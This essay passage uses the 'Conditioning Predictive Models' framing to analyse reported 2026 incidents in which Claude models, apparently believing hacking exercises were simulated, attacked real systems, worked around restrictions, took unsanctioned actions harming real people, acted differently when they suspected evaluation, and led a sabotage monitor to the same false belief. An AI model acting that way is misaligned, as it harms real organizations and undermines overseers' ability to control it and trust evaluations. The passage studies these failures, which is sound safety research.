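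*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor with a kind of camera. The camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, in which people put text on the internet and developers collect and filter it. A prompt is an observation through this camera. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the prompt, and predicts what text would come next in those worlds. The inference can run backwards in time. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that the treasure was probably there yesterday.

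This gives people a practical version of the sealed room. They can show the model a text in which a researcher starts a project, and ask for a text describing the results a year later. To predict that text well, the model has to work out what the researcher did in between.

But users can only show the model text, and cannot make it assume that the text is true. A prompt laid out like a newspaper report is evidence that such a text exists, which is weaker than evidence that the newspaper published it. Adding a web address doesn't solve this, since somebody could have faked that too. A good predictor therefore has to allow for the possibility that somebody wrote the prompt specially for an AI to read.

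Suppose one prompt in 100 of a certain kind comes from a test, and that a suspiciously convenient detail is 50 times as common in tests as in ordinary use. After reading a prompt with that detail, the predictor should give odds of 50 to 99 that the prompt comes from a test, or about one chance in three. The same reasoning made the twenty zeros in a row suspicious, but here it involves no keepers. The training text contains much about language models and how their developers test them, so a model can assign probability to being in a test without using any metacosmology.

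*Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves open whether this picture still fits a model after further training with human feedback. Most evidence about how models treat artificial settings comes from models that have had some kind of further training and that act on computers as well as predict text.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Each test was a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The prompts described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote that its next step would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached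 correctly gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first concluded that the models believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were simulated. It withdrew part of this account in a longer assessment in September 2026, because the account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

For the new assessment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

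The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Its belief varied widely during the run, although the correct answer never changed. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it carried out the plan, it acknowledged this in almost none of them. The share rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript for the second time.

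A cleaner experiment used an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. In its original run, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. The researchers reran it from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. They then inserted a sentence into its reasoning. When the sentence stated that the setting was simulated, the model never backed off, and when it stated that the setting was real, the model always did. With a neutral sentence, it backed off 14% of the time. The events before the inserted sentence were the same each time, so the difference in behavior came from what the model had apparently concluded about its surroundings.

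Mythos 5 was much harder to influence. At one point in its run, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in 88% when given stronger evidence of a real connection. It still took the next step outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

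This suggests that Mythos 5's task partly shaped its beliefs. In the argument about keepers, by contrast, a predictor's prior makes it believe in a simulation, and that belief changes its output. Mythos 5 seems to have judged the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no single cause in the model's training. Anthropic's tools for reading a network's internal state gave weak signs that the model had doubts it did not write down, but those tools can produce false readings.

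The research model's mistake is closer to the original argument. After a long series of checks, it decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. No web page or security certificate can count against a perfect replica, just as no observation can count against keepers who copy faithfully. The conclusion then depends only on the prior probability, which should be tiny because test designers cannot copy the whole internet. The model did find some apparent flaws in the replica, including replies that seemed to arrive too fast. But a separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model in the run had judged that only 31% did.

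The suspected simulators in all these cases were test designers. They exist, they had stated in the prompt that the setting was simulated, and exercises of this kind usually are simulated. A model can believe in them on ordinary evidence, without comparing program lengths or asking why it is a computer rather than a rock. The experiments show that believing a setting is artificial can change what a network does, but they do not support the idea that networks reason about simulators in distant places.

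The belief can also spread to other systems. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behavior. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude as well that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Unintended actions on real websites don't always involve such a belief. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which models submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction to reach data. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A model can do that while knowing that the website is real.

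### Behaving differently in a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may become more careful. In February 2026, the broker Upstox's news service reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being trained or evaluated. The suspicion had a "moderate effect" on its behavior, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this had stopped the company from finding important problems.

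In the hacking exercises, models that believed the setting was artificial took less care, because an attack on a simulated company has no victims. But a model that thinks people are using an artificial setting to judge its conduct has a reason to behave well. To predict how believing a setting is artificial will change a model's behavior, we therefore also need to know what the model thinks the setting is for, just as the effect of a belief in keepers depends on what the keepers want.

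A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, raised the same problem. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a true simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

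It is hard to measure improvement by reconstructing an incident, because a model that seems more careful may only have recognized the test. In Anthropic's own reconstruction of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly in this case, that the setting was simulated. Their behavior may be a poor guide to what they would do in a setting they believed was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

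A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is a weak excuse for its behavior, because its goal of finishing the task may have produced the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model mentions in its reasoning that the setting is simulated.
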